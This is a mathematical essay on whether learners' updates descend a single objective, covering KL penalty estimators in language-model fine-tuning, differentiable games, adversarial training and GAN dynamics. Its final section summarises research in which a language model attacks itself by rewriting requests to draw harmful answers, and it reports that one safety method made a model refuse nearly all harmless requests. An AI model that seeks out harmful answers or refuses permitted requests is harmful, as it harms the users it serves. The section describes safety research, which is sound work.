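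For example, suppose there are two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives the first a probability of p = s(θ). The average gradients with respect to θ are these:

| p | Correct gradient | From k₁ | From k₂ | From k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.90 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.400 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.490 |

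Near the reference model k₃ is harmless, but at p = 0.99 it pulls p back towards the reference about eleven times too strongly. If the first response gets a reward of 1, the second gets 0 and β is 0.2, the stated objective is highest at p = 0.993. Training with k₃ in the loss settles at 0.910, and training with k₁ in the loss drives p towards 1. Each update descends a fixed function, but not the one stated.

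With longer responses, the penalty's part of the update may not be the gradient of any function. Suppose a second token appears only with probability s(θ₁), and θ₂ controls which token it is. If developers differentiate k₃ token by token, the penalty's update to θ₂ depends on θ₁, because θ₁ determines how often the second token appears. But its update to θ₁ doesn't depend on θ₂, so this part of the update fails the symmetry test.

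The measured effects fit the table. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a weak penalty and found little difference between k₃ and the correct gradient, probably because the model stayed close to its reference. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from a much larger divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k₃ did little to reduce it.

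*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared putting k₃ in the loss with subtracting k₁ from the reward. Subtracting k₁ from the reward gives the right gradient, because the policy gradient then accounts for the changing probabilities of the responses. With β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.21% higher with this method, in relative terms, on mathematics and 19.06% higher on science questions unlike its training data. For a Llama model, the gains were 15.94% and 3.65%. Training with k₃ in the loss was still stable throughout, despite the wrong gradient, whereas subtracting k₃ from the reward led to partial or complete collapse.

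Reusing a batch introduces another error, since the samples then come from π_old. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, pointed out that GRPO's penalty lacks the ratio needed to correct for this. The corrected estimator for each token is

(π_θ/π_old)·(u − 1 − ln u).

The ratio also corrects the gradient of the token's own penalty, because the samples now come from a distribution that doesn't depend on θ, and all of the dependence on θ is inside the expression that the software differentiates. DeepSeek adopted this form for DeepSeek-V3.2, explaining that the original k₃ gives very large weights to tokens that are far less likely under the current model than under the reference model. If the current probability is 0.001 and the reference probability is 0.1, k₃ pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of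 99, compared with about 4.6 for the corrected version on fresh data. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty or none can work better in some domains, such as mathematics.

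## When do several learners' updates amount to descent on one function?

Several learners' updates amount to descent on one function when the learners share a loss. This also holds for learners with different losses whenever the matrix of partial derivatives of their combined update is symmetric, a test that the shortened policy gradient failed.

A differentiable game has several learners, or players, each with its own parameters and its own smooth loss, which may depend on everyone's parameters. Suppose player 1 controls x and has the loss ℓ₁, while player 2 controls y and has the loss ℓ₂. The slopes they follow are

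ξ = (∂ℓ₁/∂x, ∂ℓ₂/∂y).

This list is the simultaneous gradient, and all the players step against it at once. It leaves out ∂ℓ₁/∂y, the effect of player 2's parameter on player 1's loss, because player 1 can't change y and player 2 lowers a different loss.

The game Jacobian J is the matrix of ξ's partial derivatives. Its first row is (∂²ℓ₁/∂x², ∂²ℓ₁/∂x∂y) and its second row is (∂²ℓ₂/∂x∂y, ∂²ℓ₂/∂y²). The two entries off the diagonal come from different losses, so nothing forces them to match. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, split this matrix into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

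J = S + A, where S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and A = ½(J − Jᵀ).

If A is zero everywhere, then J is symmetric, so ξ is the gradient of a single function φ and the game is a potential game. When only one player changes its parameters, φ changes by exactly as much as that player's loss.

Players with opposed losses can still be descending a single function. Suppose one player adjusts x to reduce ℓ₁ = x² + y², and the other adjusts y to reduce ℓ₂ = −(x² + y²). Their combined gradient is ξ = (2x, −2y), which is the gradient of x² − y². This works because each loss contains the other player's parameter only in a separate term, so neither player's choice affects the gradient the other follows. Descent on x² − y² takes x to zero but makes y grow without bound unless it starts at zero, so the existence of a potential doesn't guarantee that training converges.

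### Two learners in a circle

Now let ℓ₁ = xy and ℓ₂ = −xy. When y is positive, player 1 gains by lowering x, and when x is positive, player 2 gains by raising y. The simultaneous gradient is (y, −x), and J has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This time S is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues called such games Hamiltonian, after the physics equations for frictionless motion, in which total energy stays constant.

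If the steps are infinitely small, x² + y² stays constant. x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so x² + y² changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0. Starting from (1, 0), the pair moves around a circle and returns to its starting point. In each lap, player 1's loss rises to ½ and falls to −½ twice, even though player 1 always moves x in the direction that lowers it. The only Nash equilibrium is the centre of the circle, which the pair never approaches.

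No function can decrease all the way along a path that returns to its starting point, so this game has no potential and no strict Lyapunov function. The quantity x² + y² stays constant along each path, so it is a Lyapunov function only in the weak sense that it never increases.

Real training takes finite steps, and here each one increases the distance from the centre. A step of size η takes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), which multiplies that distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005 per step, or about 1.64 after 100 steps. Halving the step size and taking 200 steps gives about 1.28, so smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it.

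A Hamiltonian game need not be zero-sum. With ℓ₁ = x(y − b) and ℓ₂ = −(x − a)y, the players circle the point (a, b) in the same way, although their losses add up to ay − bx. Being zero-sum is also a very weak condition when there are many players because, as Letcher and colleagues observe, any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player whose loss is minus the sum of everyone else's.

### Adding friction

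If we penalize large parameters by adding e·x²/2 to the first player's loss and e·y²/2 to the second's, with e > 0, the simultaneous gradient becomes (ex + y, −x + ey), and J has rows (e, 1) and (−1, e). Both diagonal entries of S are now e, and A is unchanged.

With small steps, x² + y² falls at a rate of 2e times its current value, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. For e = 1 this is the spiral described earlier. The updates have no potential, however large e is, because A never becomes zero. Although x² + y² is proportional to the players' total loss, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂, neither player's update is a gradient step on that total.

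The friction has to be strong enough for the step size. Each step multiplies x² + y² by (1 − ηe)² + η², which is below 1 only if η is smaller than 2e/(1 + e²). With e = 0.01 the limit is about 0.02, so updates with η = 0.1 still spiral outward.

Letcher and colleagues ran a test with weak friction and strong rotation, using the losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy. The step-size limit is again about 0.02. Plain updates converged very slowly with steps of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1. The last two runs diverged because the steps were too long, but a developer who saw only those runs might conclude that the learners had no resting point.

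### Bending the path inward

Once A is known, an algorithm can correct for the rotation. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed symplectic gradient adjustment, which replaces ξ with

ξ + λAᵀξ.

The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and computing the correction takes about as much computation as two extra gradient calculations. In the xy game, Aᵀξ is (x, y), so stepping against it leads straight to the centre. The full adjusted update steps against (λx + y, −x + λy), which is the simultaneous gradient of the game with friction when e = λ.

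The adjustment therefore gives the learners the updates of a different game, one that penalizes large parameters. It doesn't reveal an objective that the original learners were already optimizing, and without the adjustment they still cycle.

The adjusted update can even make a player act against its own interest. At x = 1 and y = −0.5, player 1's loss is −0.5, and raising x would lower it. With λ = 1 and a step of 0.1, the adjusted update lowers x to 0.95, which raises the loss to −0.475 if y stays fixed. Letcher and colleagues write that the players are "but a means to an end", and they accept such moves because they want the joint process to settle.

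In the test with weak friction, the adjusted updates converged at step sizes of 0.01 and 0.032 and began to overshoot only at 0.1. Another experiment used a zero-sum game like the xy game to compare the adjusted updates with optimistic gradient descent, which extrapolates from the last two gradients. Plain updates oscillated. At its best step size, the optimistic method was faster than the adjusted updates, but it diverged at step sizes below 0.3 or above 1.2, while the adjusted updates converged over a much wider range. With four players, the optimistic method was slower throughout and diverged above 0.22. The adjustment also helped small generative adversarial networks reproduce all 16 clusters in an artificial dataset. These are all toy problems, and Letcher and colleagues doubt that their method is the best available.

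The correction can also make learners converge to a point they should move away from. Letcher and colleagues give an example with losses −εx²/2 − xy and −εy²/2 + xy, where ε is small and positive. Each player's squared term lowers its loss as it moves away from zero, and plain updates spiral outward. The adjusted updates still converge to the origin when λ is greater than ε. The full algorithm chooses the sign of λ to avoid this.

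The function ½|ξ|² is zero exactly where all the players' updates stop, and descending it in a Hamiltonian game leads to an equilibrium. But it cannot replace the players' losses as the objective in every game, because it measures only how close the players are to stopping, and some stopping points are the worst available. For example, if two players share the loss −½(x² + y²), their updates stop only at the origin, where the loss is at its maximum, and descending ½|ξ|² takes them there.

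### Limits of the split

The split applies to the Jacobian and does not always divide the game itself into a cooperative part and a competitive one. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a game's simultaneous gradient is not always the sum of the simultaneous gradients of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game.

A game with two parameters need not be the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. In a Hamiltonian game the diagonal of J is zero, so the first component of ξ depends only on y and the second only on x. The off-diagonal entries of J are therefore a function of y and a function of x, and since they must be opposite at every point, both are constant. For the losses xy² and −xy², the off-diagonal entries of A are 2y and −2y, which vary with y. A potential game contributes nothing to A and a Hamiltonian game contributes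 only constants, so no sum of the two produces this game.

The split also depends on the coordinates. Rotating the axes preserves it, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, but stretching them doesn't. Letcher and colleagues discuss the losses xy and 2xy, for which ξ = (y, 2x). The off-diagonal entries of J are 1 and 2. Because they differ, there is no potential, even though the two players want the same thing. If we replace y with v = y/√2, x changes at the rate −√2·v and v at the rate −√2·x, which is steepest descent on √2·xv, and this equals xy. The two-state reinforcement learning example with the missing discount factor worked the same way, since its update was a true gradient with one component rescaled.

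The direction of steepest descent depends on how distance is measured, so even a single learner can fail the symmetry test. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) gives an example in which a player has two actions, A worth 0 and B worth 1. The player follows the replicator rule: the probability of an action grows in proportion to its current size and to how far the action's payoff exceeds the average. The probabilities a and b then change at the rates −ab and b − b². The derivative of the first rate with respect to b is −a, and the derivative of the second with respect to a is zero, so the test fails even though the player's expected payoff, b, always rises.

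Legacci and colleagues recover a gradient by measuring distance with the Shahshahani metric, in which a small change dx in a probability x has length dx/√x. The same change is therefore ten times as long at a probability of 0.01 as near 1. Under this metric, a player following the replicator rule always moves in the direction that increases its own payoff fastest.

In the xy game, however, the learners follow a closed loop, and no way of measuring distance can turn a closed loop into a descent. A path that keeps returning to the same point is therefore stronger evidence that learners lack a single objective than a failed symmetry test in one set of coordinates.

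### Splitting a finite game

A true decomposition exists for games with finitely many strategies. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) draw such a game as a network. Each point is a combination of strategies, and each link joins two combinations that differ in one player's choice. The link is labelled with the amount that player gains by switching.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose an outsider adds a reward for agreement, so that each player also receives ½ when the coins match and loses ½ when they differ. The first player now gains 3 by switching to a match, and the second gains 1 by switching to a mismatch. The following four switches go once around the network:

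| Switch | Player who switches | Gain | Harmonic part | Potential part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads to heads and tails | Second | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Heads and tails to both tails | First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both tails to tails and heads | Second | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Tails and heads to both heads | First | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The gains around the loop add up to 8, an average of 2 per switch. The game therefore has no potential, because the loop ends where it started and changes in a potential would add up to zero. Subtracting 2 from each gain leaves −1, 1, −1 and 1, which add up to zero and are the changes in a potential that is ½ when the coins match and −½ when they differ. So the potential part of the game is the outsider's reward, and the cyclic part is the original game of matching pennies.

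Candogan and colleagues call a game harmonic if the gains from all possible switches add up to zero at every combination of strategies. Plain matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are both harmonic. In matching pennies with both coins showing heads, for example, the first player would lose 2 by switching and the second would gain 2. Candogan and colleagues prove that every finite game is the sum of a potential game, a harmonic game and a nonstrategic remainder, such as a payoff to one player that depends only on what the other does. Unlike the split of the Jacobian, this decomposition always gives components that are themselves games.

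The two main components have different kinds of equilibria. A finite potential game always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. A harmonic game almost never does, but it always has one in which every player chooses all its strategies with equal probability.

A game can also be close to having a potential. If no payoff differs by more than ε from the corresponding payoff in some potential game, then at any equilibrium of the potential game, no player of the original game can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. The potential can therefore serve as an approximate objective when ε is small compared with the stakes. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) builds on the decomposition to score each finite game by how close it is to a potential game, and the score is zero exactly when the game is harmonic.

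Extending this to games with continuous parameters is harder. Letcher and colleagues left it as an open problem, and Zhou and colleagues offer two answers. The first separates out an exact potential game and leaves a remainder that only approximates a rotating game. The second separates out an exact rotating game, and its remainder only approximates a potential game. The flow in the rotating part preserves volume, so learners may repeatedly return near their starting point or drift off to infinity. Zhou and colleagues define the first decomposition for payoffs whose squares have a finite integral over the whole parameter space. The xy game, the standard example, doesn't meet this condition, so the theory doesn't yet cover it.

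### Learners that keep coming back

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove that circling like that in the xy game occurs much more generally, not only with crude gradient steps. In their setting, each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far. At each moment, the player chooses the probabilities that maximise its expected total minus a penalty that discourages it from putting all its probability on one action. Different penalties give different well-known learning rules, including the replicator rule.

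Suppose two such players meet in a zero-sum game that has an interior equilibrium, one in which each player uses all its actions. By the theorem, almost every path in continuous time returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This holds even if the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players in which each linked pair plays a zero-sum game.

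The proof uses two facts about the differences between a player's running totals, which determine that player's probabilities. The first is that the motion of these differences preserves volume. How fast a player's totals change depends only on what the others do, so a ball of starting points can change shape but can't shrink. The second is that a certain quantity stays constant along every path. In matching pennies under the replicator rule, if the players show heads with probabilities p and q, this quantity amounts to the product p(1 − p)·q(1 − q). Starting from p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the product is 0.04. When p has fallen to 0.5, q must be 0.2, and the players keep circling the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5) without getting any closer.

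Together these facts imply the return. The paths carry a small ball of starting points to one image after one unit of time, another after two, and so on. These images all have the same volume, and the constant quantity confines them to a bounded region, so only a limited number can fit without overlapping. Two of them must therefore overlap, and running time backwards from the overlap shows that some paths that start in the ball later return to it.

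Each player does well as measured by regret, the amount by which the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten what the player actually did. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, whatever the opponent does. The average of the strategies played also approaches an equilibrium, while the strategies themselves keep circling. Regret alone therefore can't be used to tell whether the players are settling down.

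Without an interior equilibrium, the quantity that was constant in the previous case falls as the players abandon actions that no equilibrium uses. It then levels off, and the players keep shifting among the remaining actions. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomises in it, which Mertikopoulos and colleagues call "a fairly restrictive requirement".

Legacci and colleagues extend recurrence under the replicator rule to all harmonic games, including some that are not zero-sum. In their plots of mixtures of a harmonic game and a potential game, the recurrence breaks down as the potential part grows. In potential games, the same rule increases the potential and converges.

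All these recurrence theorems assume continuous time. With finite steps, the standard version of the replicator rule diverges from the equilibrium in matching pennies, just as the gradient steps did in the xy game. Legacci and colleagues also report, from earlier work, that an optimistic version converges quickly if the players observe their payoffs exactly but diverges if they don't.

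## Does an adversary give the learner a fixed loss?

An adversary gives the learner a fixed loss if it always plays a best response. The learner then faces the worst loss that any allowed attack could cause, which is a fixed function of the learner's parameters. If the adversary is also learning in small steps, the two are players in a game, and the learner's parameters may cycle.

Let the loss be L = θd. The learner chooses θ to lower L, and the adversary chooses d between −1 and 1 to raise it. A perfect adversary plays d = 1 when θ is positive and d = −1 when θ is negative, so the learner's loss is |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals 0. A learner that starts at 0.55 and takes steps of 0.1 reaches 0.05 after five steps and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05.

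An adversary trained by gradient steps instead changes d at the rate θ, while θ changes at the rate −d. This is the xy game with limits on one player. Suppose θ starts at 2 and d at 0, and the steps are very small. The adversary soon reaches its limit of d = 1 and stays there while θ falls to 0. The pair (θ, d) then follows a circle of radius 1, and |θ| rises to 1 and falls back to 0 twice in each lap. The worst-case loss |θ| is still a fixed objective, but it isn't a Lyapunov function for this process.

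In the cases in between, where the adversary learns κ times as fast as the learner, the circle becomes an ellipse and θ eventually stays within 1/√κ of the minimum. If the adversary is a hundred times as fast, that distance is 0.1. So the learner can behave almost as if it were descending |θ|, even though the adversary never plays an exact best response.

### Danskin's theorem

Write the worst-case loss as φ(θ) = max g(θ, δ), where the maximum is over all attacks δ in an allowed set S. Differentiating φ looks difficult because the best attack changes with θ. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, removes the difficulty. If S is closed and bounded, g has a continuous gradient in θ, and a single attack δ* attains the maximum, then

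∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

The learner can therefore find the best attack, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual. The bread trader got the wrong gradient by holding the price fixed when it depended on output. The attack also depends on θ, but it already maximizes the loss, so a small shift in the attack has no first-order effect on the loss, and the data part of the gradient is zero.

If several attacks tie for the maximum, φ may have a kink and no gradient. The theorem then gives only directional derivatives, a limitation that *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) points out. The rate at which φ changes in a direction h is the largest value of h·∇_θ g among the tied attacks. In the example, every d ties at θ = 0, and φ rises at rate 1 whichever way θ moves.

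### Training classifiers on attacked images

An image classifier can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to train classifiers that resist such changes by minimising

ρ(θ) = average over images x with labels y of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where the maximum is over all changes δ that alter each pixel by at most ε. The appeal of this objective is that a low value is a guarantee. If the worst allowed change to an image causes a low loss, so does every other allowed change.

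Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many local maxima in δ. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. It starts from a random allowed change, repeatedly moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any pixel change that exceeds the limit. The classifier then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when the maximum is only approximated.

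To test how good the approximation was, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but accepted that the search could miss a rare attack that raises the loss much more.

The strength of the training adversary mattered a great deal. The table gives the accuracy of the larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The adversary could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

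| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under a one-step attack | Under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by a one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by a 7-step attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, yet failed completely against the stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that the one-step method produces a narrow range of changes, which a network can learn to recognise. The loss at whatever change a weak attack produces is also a fixed function of θ, and training can make that function very small without making ρ small.

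On handwritten digits, an easier task, their best network had 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Very small networks trained against the strong attack learned to give the same answer to every image, so even a clear objective can have a poor minimum. These early results matter here because they show how the formulation works.

### When several attacks tie

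Mądry and colleagues also claimed, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that when several attacks tie for the highest loss, stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false, because even an arbitrarily small step can raise the worst-case loss.

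Their counterexample, as given in Cevher's slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, is a game with loss θd, where the learner chooses θ and the adversary chooses d between −1 and 1. At θ = 0, every d is a best attack. If the learner uses d = 1, the gradient is 1, and a descent step of size η moves θ to −η, which raises the worst-case loss φ from 0 to η. The original proof showed that moving along the gradient raises φ and inferred that moving against it must lower φ. That inference fails at a kink, such as the one at θ = 0, because moving in either direction can raise φ.

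No step could have helped at θ = 0, which is already the minimum, but the same failure can happen where improvement is possible. Suppose a model has parameters x and y, both currently 0, and only two attacks matter. Attack A causes a loss of 1 + x + y and attack B a loss of 1 − 2x + y, so both losses are currently 1. The gradient for A is (1, 1), and a step of 0.1 against it lowers A's loss to 0.8 but raises B's, and therefore the worst-case loss, to 1.1. Lowering only y by 0.1 would reduce both losses to 0.9.

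Latorre and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction, to find steps of this kind. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the algorithm as gathering several adversarial examples and finding the best weighted average of their gradients. In the two-attack example, the best weights are ⅔ for A and ⅓ for B. The weighted average is then (0, 1), so a step against it changes only y.

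Training tends to move the parameters toward ties, although exact ties are rare among all possible parameter values because φ has a gradient almost everywhere under the theorem's conditions. Each step lowers the loss from the currently worst attack until another attack becomes equally bad, and near a tie a step of ordinary size can overshoot as in the counterexample. Cevher also reports that searches from different starting points typically end at different changes with nearly the same loss, which makes near-ties common. Mądry and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern and took it as good news, since it meant that any one search was about as good as another.

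Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily throughout training. This is good evidence that the usual update makes progress, although they measured the loss at attacks found by the same imperfect search. They also argued that if the search finds only a local maximum, meaning the worst change within some smaller region, the step still lowers the loss for an adversary confined to that region. This is correct when no two changes in the region tie for worst, but the region can differ at every step, so the argument doesn't show that any single function falls throughout training.

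### An attacker with its own objective

The loss in ρ is itself a substitute for what users want, which is a classifier that makes few mistakes. The number of mistakes changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so developers train on cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. When a classifier makes a mistake, that probability is at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. Lowering the average cross-entropy therefore limits how many mistakes the classifier can make.

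Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace shortcomings of adversarial training to this substitution. It makes sense for the learner to lower an upper bound on its mistakes, but an attacker that raises the bound needn't cause any. Suppose one change to an image makes the classifier give the right label a probability of 0.34 and two wrong labels 0.33 each. The answer is still correct, with a cross-entropy of 1.08. Another change gives the right label 0.45 and a wrong one 0.54, so the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first change, even though only the second causes a mistake.

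Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. A positive margin means a mistake, so this attacker finds a mistake whenever one is possible. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting images, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In Cevher's learning curves, the new method avoids robust overfitting, a common problem in which accuracy under attack on new images declines late in training.

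After this change, the cross-entropy at the best attack is still a fixed function of θ if the best attack is unique. But Danskin's theorem no longer applies, because it requires the attacker to maximise the learner's own loss. When the attacker maximises something else, a shift in its attack can change the learner's loss to first order, so a learner that holds the attack fixed follows only part of the gradient, as the bread trader did. This problem doesn't arise with only two labels, because cross-entropy then rises and falls with the margin and both attackers choose the same attack.

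### Generative adversarial networks

Mądry's attacker starts afresh on every batch of images, so it has a chance of coming close to a best response to the current classifier. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the adversary is a second network whose parameters carry over from step to step. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. The discriminator tries to raise

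V = average of ln D(x) over real images + average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated images,

and the generator tries to lower it.

Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, sets out the result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved when they introduced GANs in 2014. Let p_r(x) and p_G(x) be the probabilities of image x among real and generated images. For each x, the discriminator wants the largest value of p_r·ln D + p_G·ln(1 − D), which occurs at

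D*(x) = p_r(x)/(p_r(x) + p_G(x)).

Substituting D* into V gives −ln 4 + 2·JS(p_r, p_G). The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS is the average of KL(p_r ‖ m) and KL(p_G ‖ m), where m is the even mixture of p_r and p_G. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and reaches its maximum, ln 2, when they don't overlap. A generator that always faces a perfect discriminator therefore has a fixed objective, which is lowest exactly when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

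Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, while the generator produces cats 80% of the time. The perfect discriminator gives a cat a 38% chance of being real and a dog a 71% chance. The divergence is 0.051, and a small shift in the generator's output from cats to dogs lowers it.

But if the discriminator stays fixed while the generator plays its best response, the generator produces only dogs, and the divergence jumps to 0.216. If the discriminator then catches up, it will favour cats. Barnett proves more generally that, against a fixed discriminator, an optimal generator turns every input into an image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. This helps explain mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Barnett also reproduces an experiment in which a generator produced one cluster of an artificial dataset at a time, moving on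 as the discriminator learned to reject each one.

### Learning where the divergence is flat

In practice the discriminator is never perfect, and researchers have disagreed about whether the divergence still explains what GAN training does. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, tested this on a problem where the divergence gives no guidance. If real data lie on one line in a plane and generated data on a parallel line, the distributions don't overlap, so the divergence is ln 2 however far apart the lines are, and its gradient is zero.

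Their experiments placed the data on a randomly chosen line in a space of several dimensions, and a simple generator had to learn the line's position and direction. Each run had 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator steps per generator step, and the researchers averaged their measurements over 1,000 runs per setting. The GAN learned the line, but the fit was worse in higher dimensions and the results were sensitive to the step size.

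The GAN in these experiments used the non-saturating generator loss, in which the generator minimises −ln D instead of ln(1 − D). When the discriminator gives a generated image a 1% chance of being real, this makes the generator's gradient 99 times as large. Against a perfect discriminator, the modified generator's update is the gradient of a fixed function, 2·KL(m ‖ p_r). But this function is infinite when the distributions don't overlap, so it can't have guided the generator towards the line either. The useful signal must have come from the discriminator's imperfection, as it gave higher ratings to points nearer the real line.

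Another of their results supports this reading. The non-saturating GAN did worse with 100 discriminator steps per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10. If training worked by descending a function that can be measured only with a perfect discriminator, more discriminator training should have helped.

Fedus and colleagues also tested gradient penalties, which discourage the discriminator's output from changing too steeply or too gently between nearby points. Other researchers had justified one such penalty by linking it to a different distance between distributions. Fedus and colleagues added it to the non-saturating GAN, where that justification doesn't apply, and it still made training more reliable on the artificial data and on three sets of images. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from the penalty's effect on how the two networks learn together. However, each penalised version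 still showed mode collapse on one image dataset.

### One real point and one generated point

A GAN small enough to solve by hand makes it easier to see how a penalty can help. Suppose every real example is the number 0 and the generator always produces the number θ. The discriminator has one parameter ψ and estimates D(x) = s(ψx), where s is the sigmoid function. It always gives the real example a probability of ½, so only its rating of θ can change. When both follow the gradient of V with very small steps,

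θ changes at the rate ψ·s(ψθ), and ψ changes at the rate −θ·s(ψθ).

If θ is positive, the discriminator lowers ψ until it scores larger numbers as less real, and the generator moves down towards 0. This gives the generator more guidance than the JS divergence, which is ln 2 for every θ except 0. But the discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The quantity θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the pair circles the equilibrium at (0, 0), as in the xy game.

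Subtracting a penalty of γψ²/2 from the discriminator's objective discourages a steep slope. The penalty adds a term −γψ to the rate of change of ψ, so θ² + ψ² changes at the rate −2γψ². This makes θ² + ψ² a Lyapunov function, though not a strict one, because it stops falling for an instant whenever ψ passes through 0. Both players still converge to the equilibrium, even though the penalty damps only the discriminator and leaves the generator's loss unchanged.

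The penalty can also be so strong that it slows convergence. Close to the equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks at a rate of about 0.5 per unit of time with γ = 1, but only about 0.025 with γ = 10, because the stronger penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets very little gradient.

The form of the penalty also matters. The penalties that Fedus and colleagues tested pull the discriminator's slope towards 1, whereas this one pulls it towards 0. A discriminator with a slope of 1 would keep pushing the generator past the correct answer, so this small GAN wouldn't converge with a penalty of that form. Such penalties evidently help larger GANs, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing practical advice from a two-parameter model.

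### The case for a falling divergence

Huang and Zhang (2022), in *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, defend the view of GAN training as descent. They consider probability distributions directly, without the networks that represent them. As a function of the generated distribution, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is strictly convex, so it has no misleading local minima. They then let each generated sample move at the velocity

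−½∇ln(1 − D*(x)),

which carries it towards places where a perfect discriminator would rate it as more likely to be real. They prove that the divergence never increases along this flow and that the generated distribution converges to the real one.

Huang and Zhang also show that a suitable algorithm for simulating this flow is equivalent to the original GAN algorithm. In their account, the two networks cooperate, with the discriminator determining the direction of the flow and the generator moving along it.

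Huang and Zhang argue that GAN training so often fails because the generator has to reproduce the moved samples with a network, and the algorithm implicitly does this by minimising the squared error between paired samples. Suppose the target samples are 0 and 1, in that order, and the generator produces 1 and 0. The two sets are identical, but the squared error is 1 for each pair. Training may then change the generator's parameters for the worse to correct an error that doesn't matter.

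This theory is compatible with the experiments of Fedus and colleagues because the flow requires a perfect discriminator at every moment and distributions that have a density, which data on a line in a plane lack. The divergence is therefore a real objective that falls throughout training for an ideal GAN, but for an actual pair of networks it only describes the end state they should reach and is not guaranteed to fall on the way.

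### Language models that attack themselves

Developers of language models face a similar choice between fixed and learning adversaries. They commonly collect prompts that draw harmful answers from a model and train the model to handle those prompts safely. The collection gives the learner a fixed loss, but attackers can write new prompts.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one model as both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The model rewrites a given request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A separate judge model labels the exchange, and the rewards for the outcome are zero-sum. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those. Without that penalty, it could win by refusing everything. Another safety method that Liu and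 colleagues tested on a Llama model nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut its compliance with harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, the defender is safe against every prompt at a Nash equilibrium. The argument assumes that a refusal always scores 0. At equilibrium the defender must average at least 0, because otherwise it could do better by refusing everything. The attacker can't lower that average by switching prompts, so no prompt brings the expected score below 0, the judge's threshold for a safe answer.

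The theorem describes an end state and doesn't show that training reaches it. The training rewards also differ from those in the theorem, adding points for output format and for preserving the request's original intent. There is also no obvious function that the updates to the shared parameters increase. The two outcome rewards always sum to zero, so their total can't measure progress, and training applies each role's reward only to the text the model wrote in that role.

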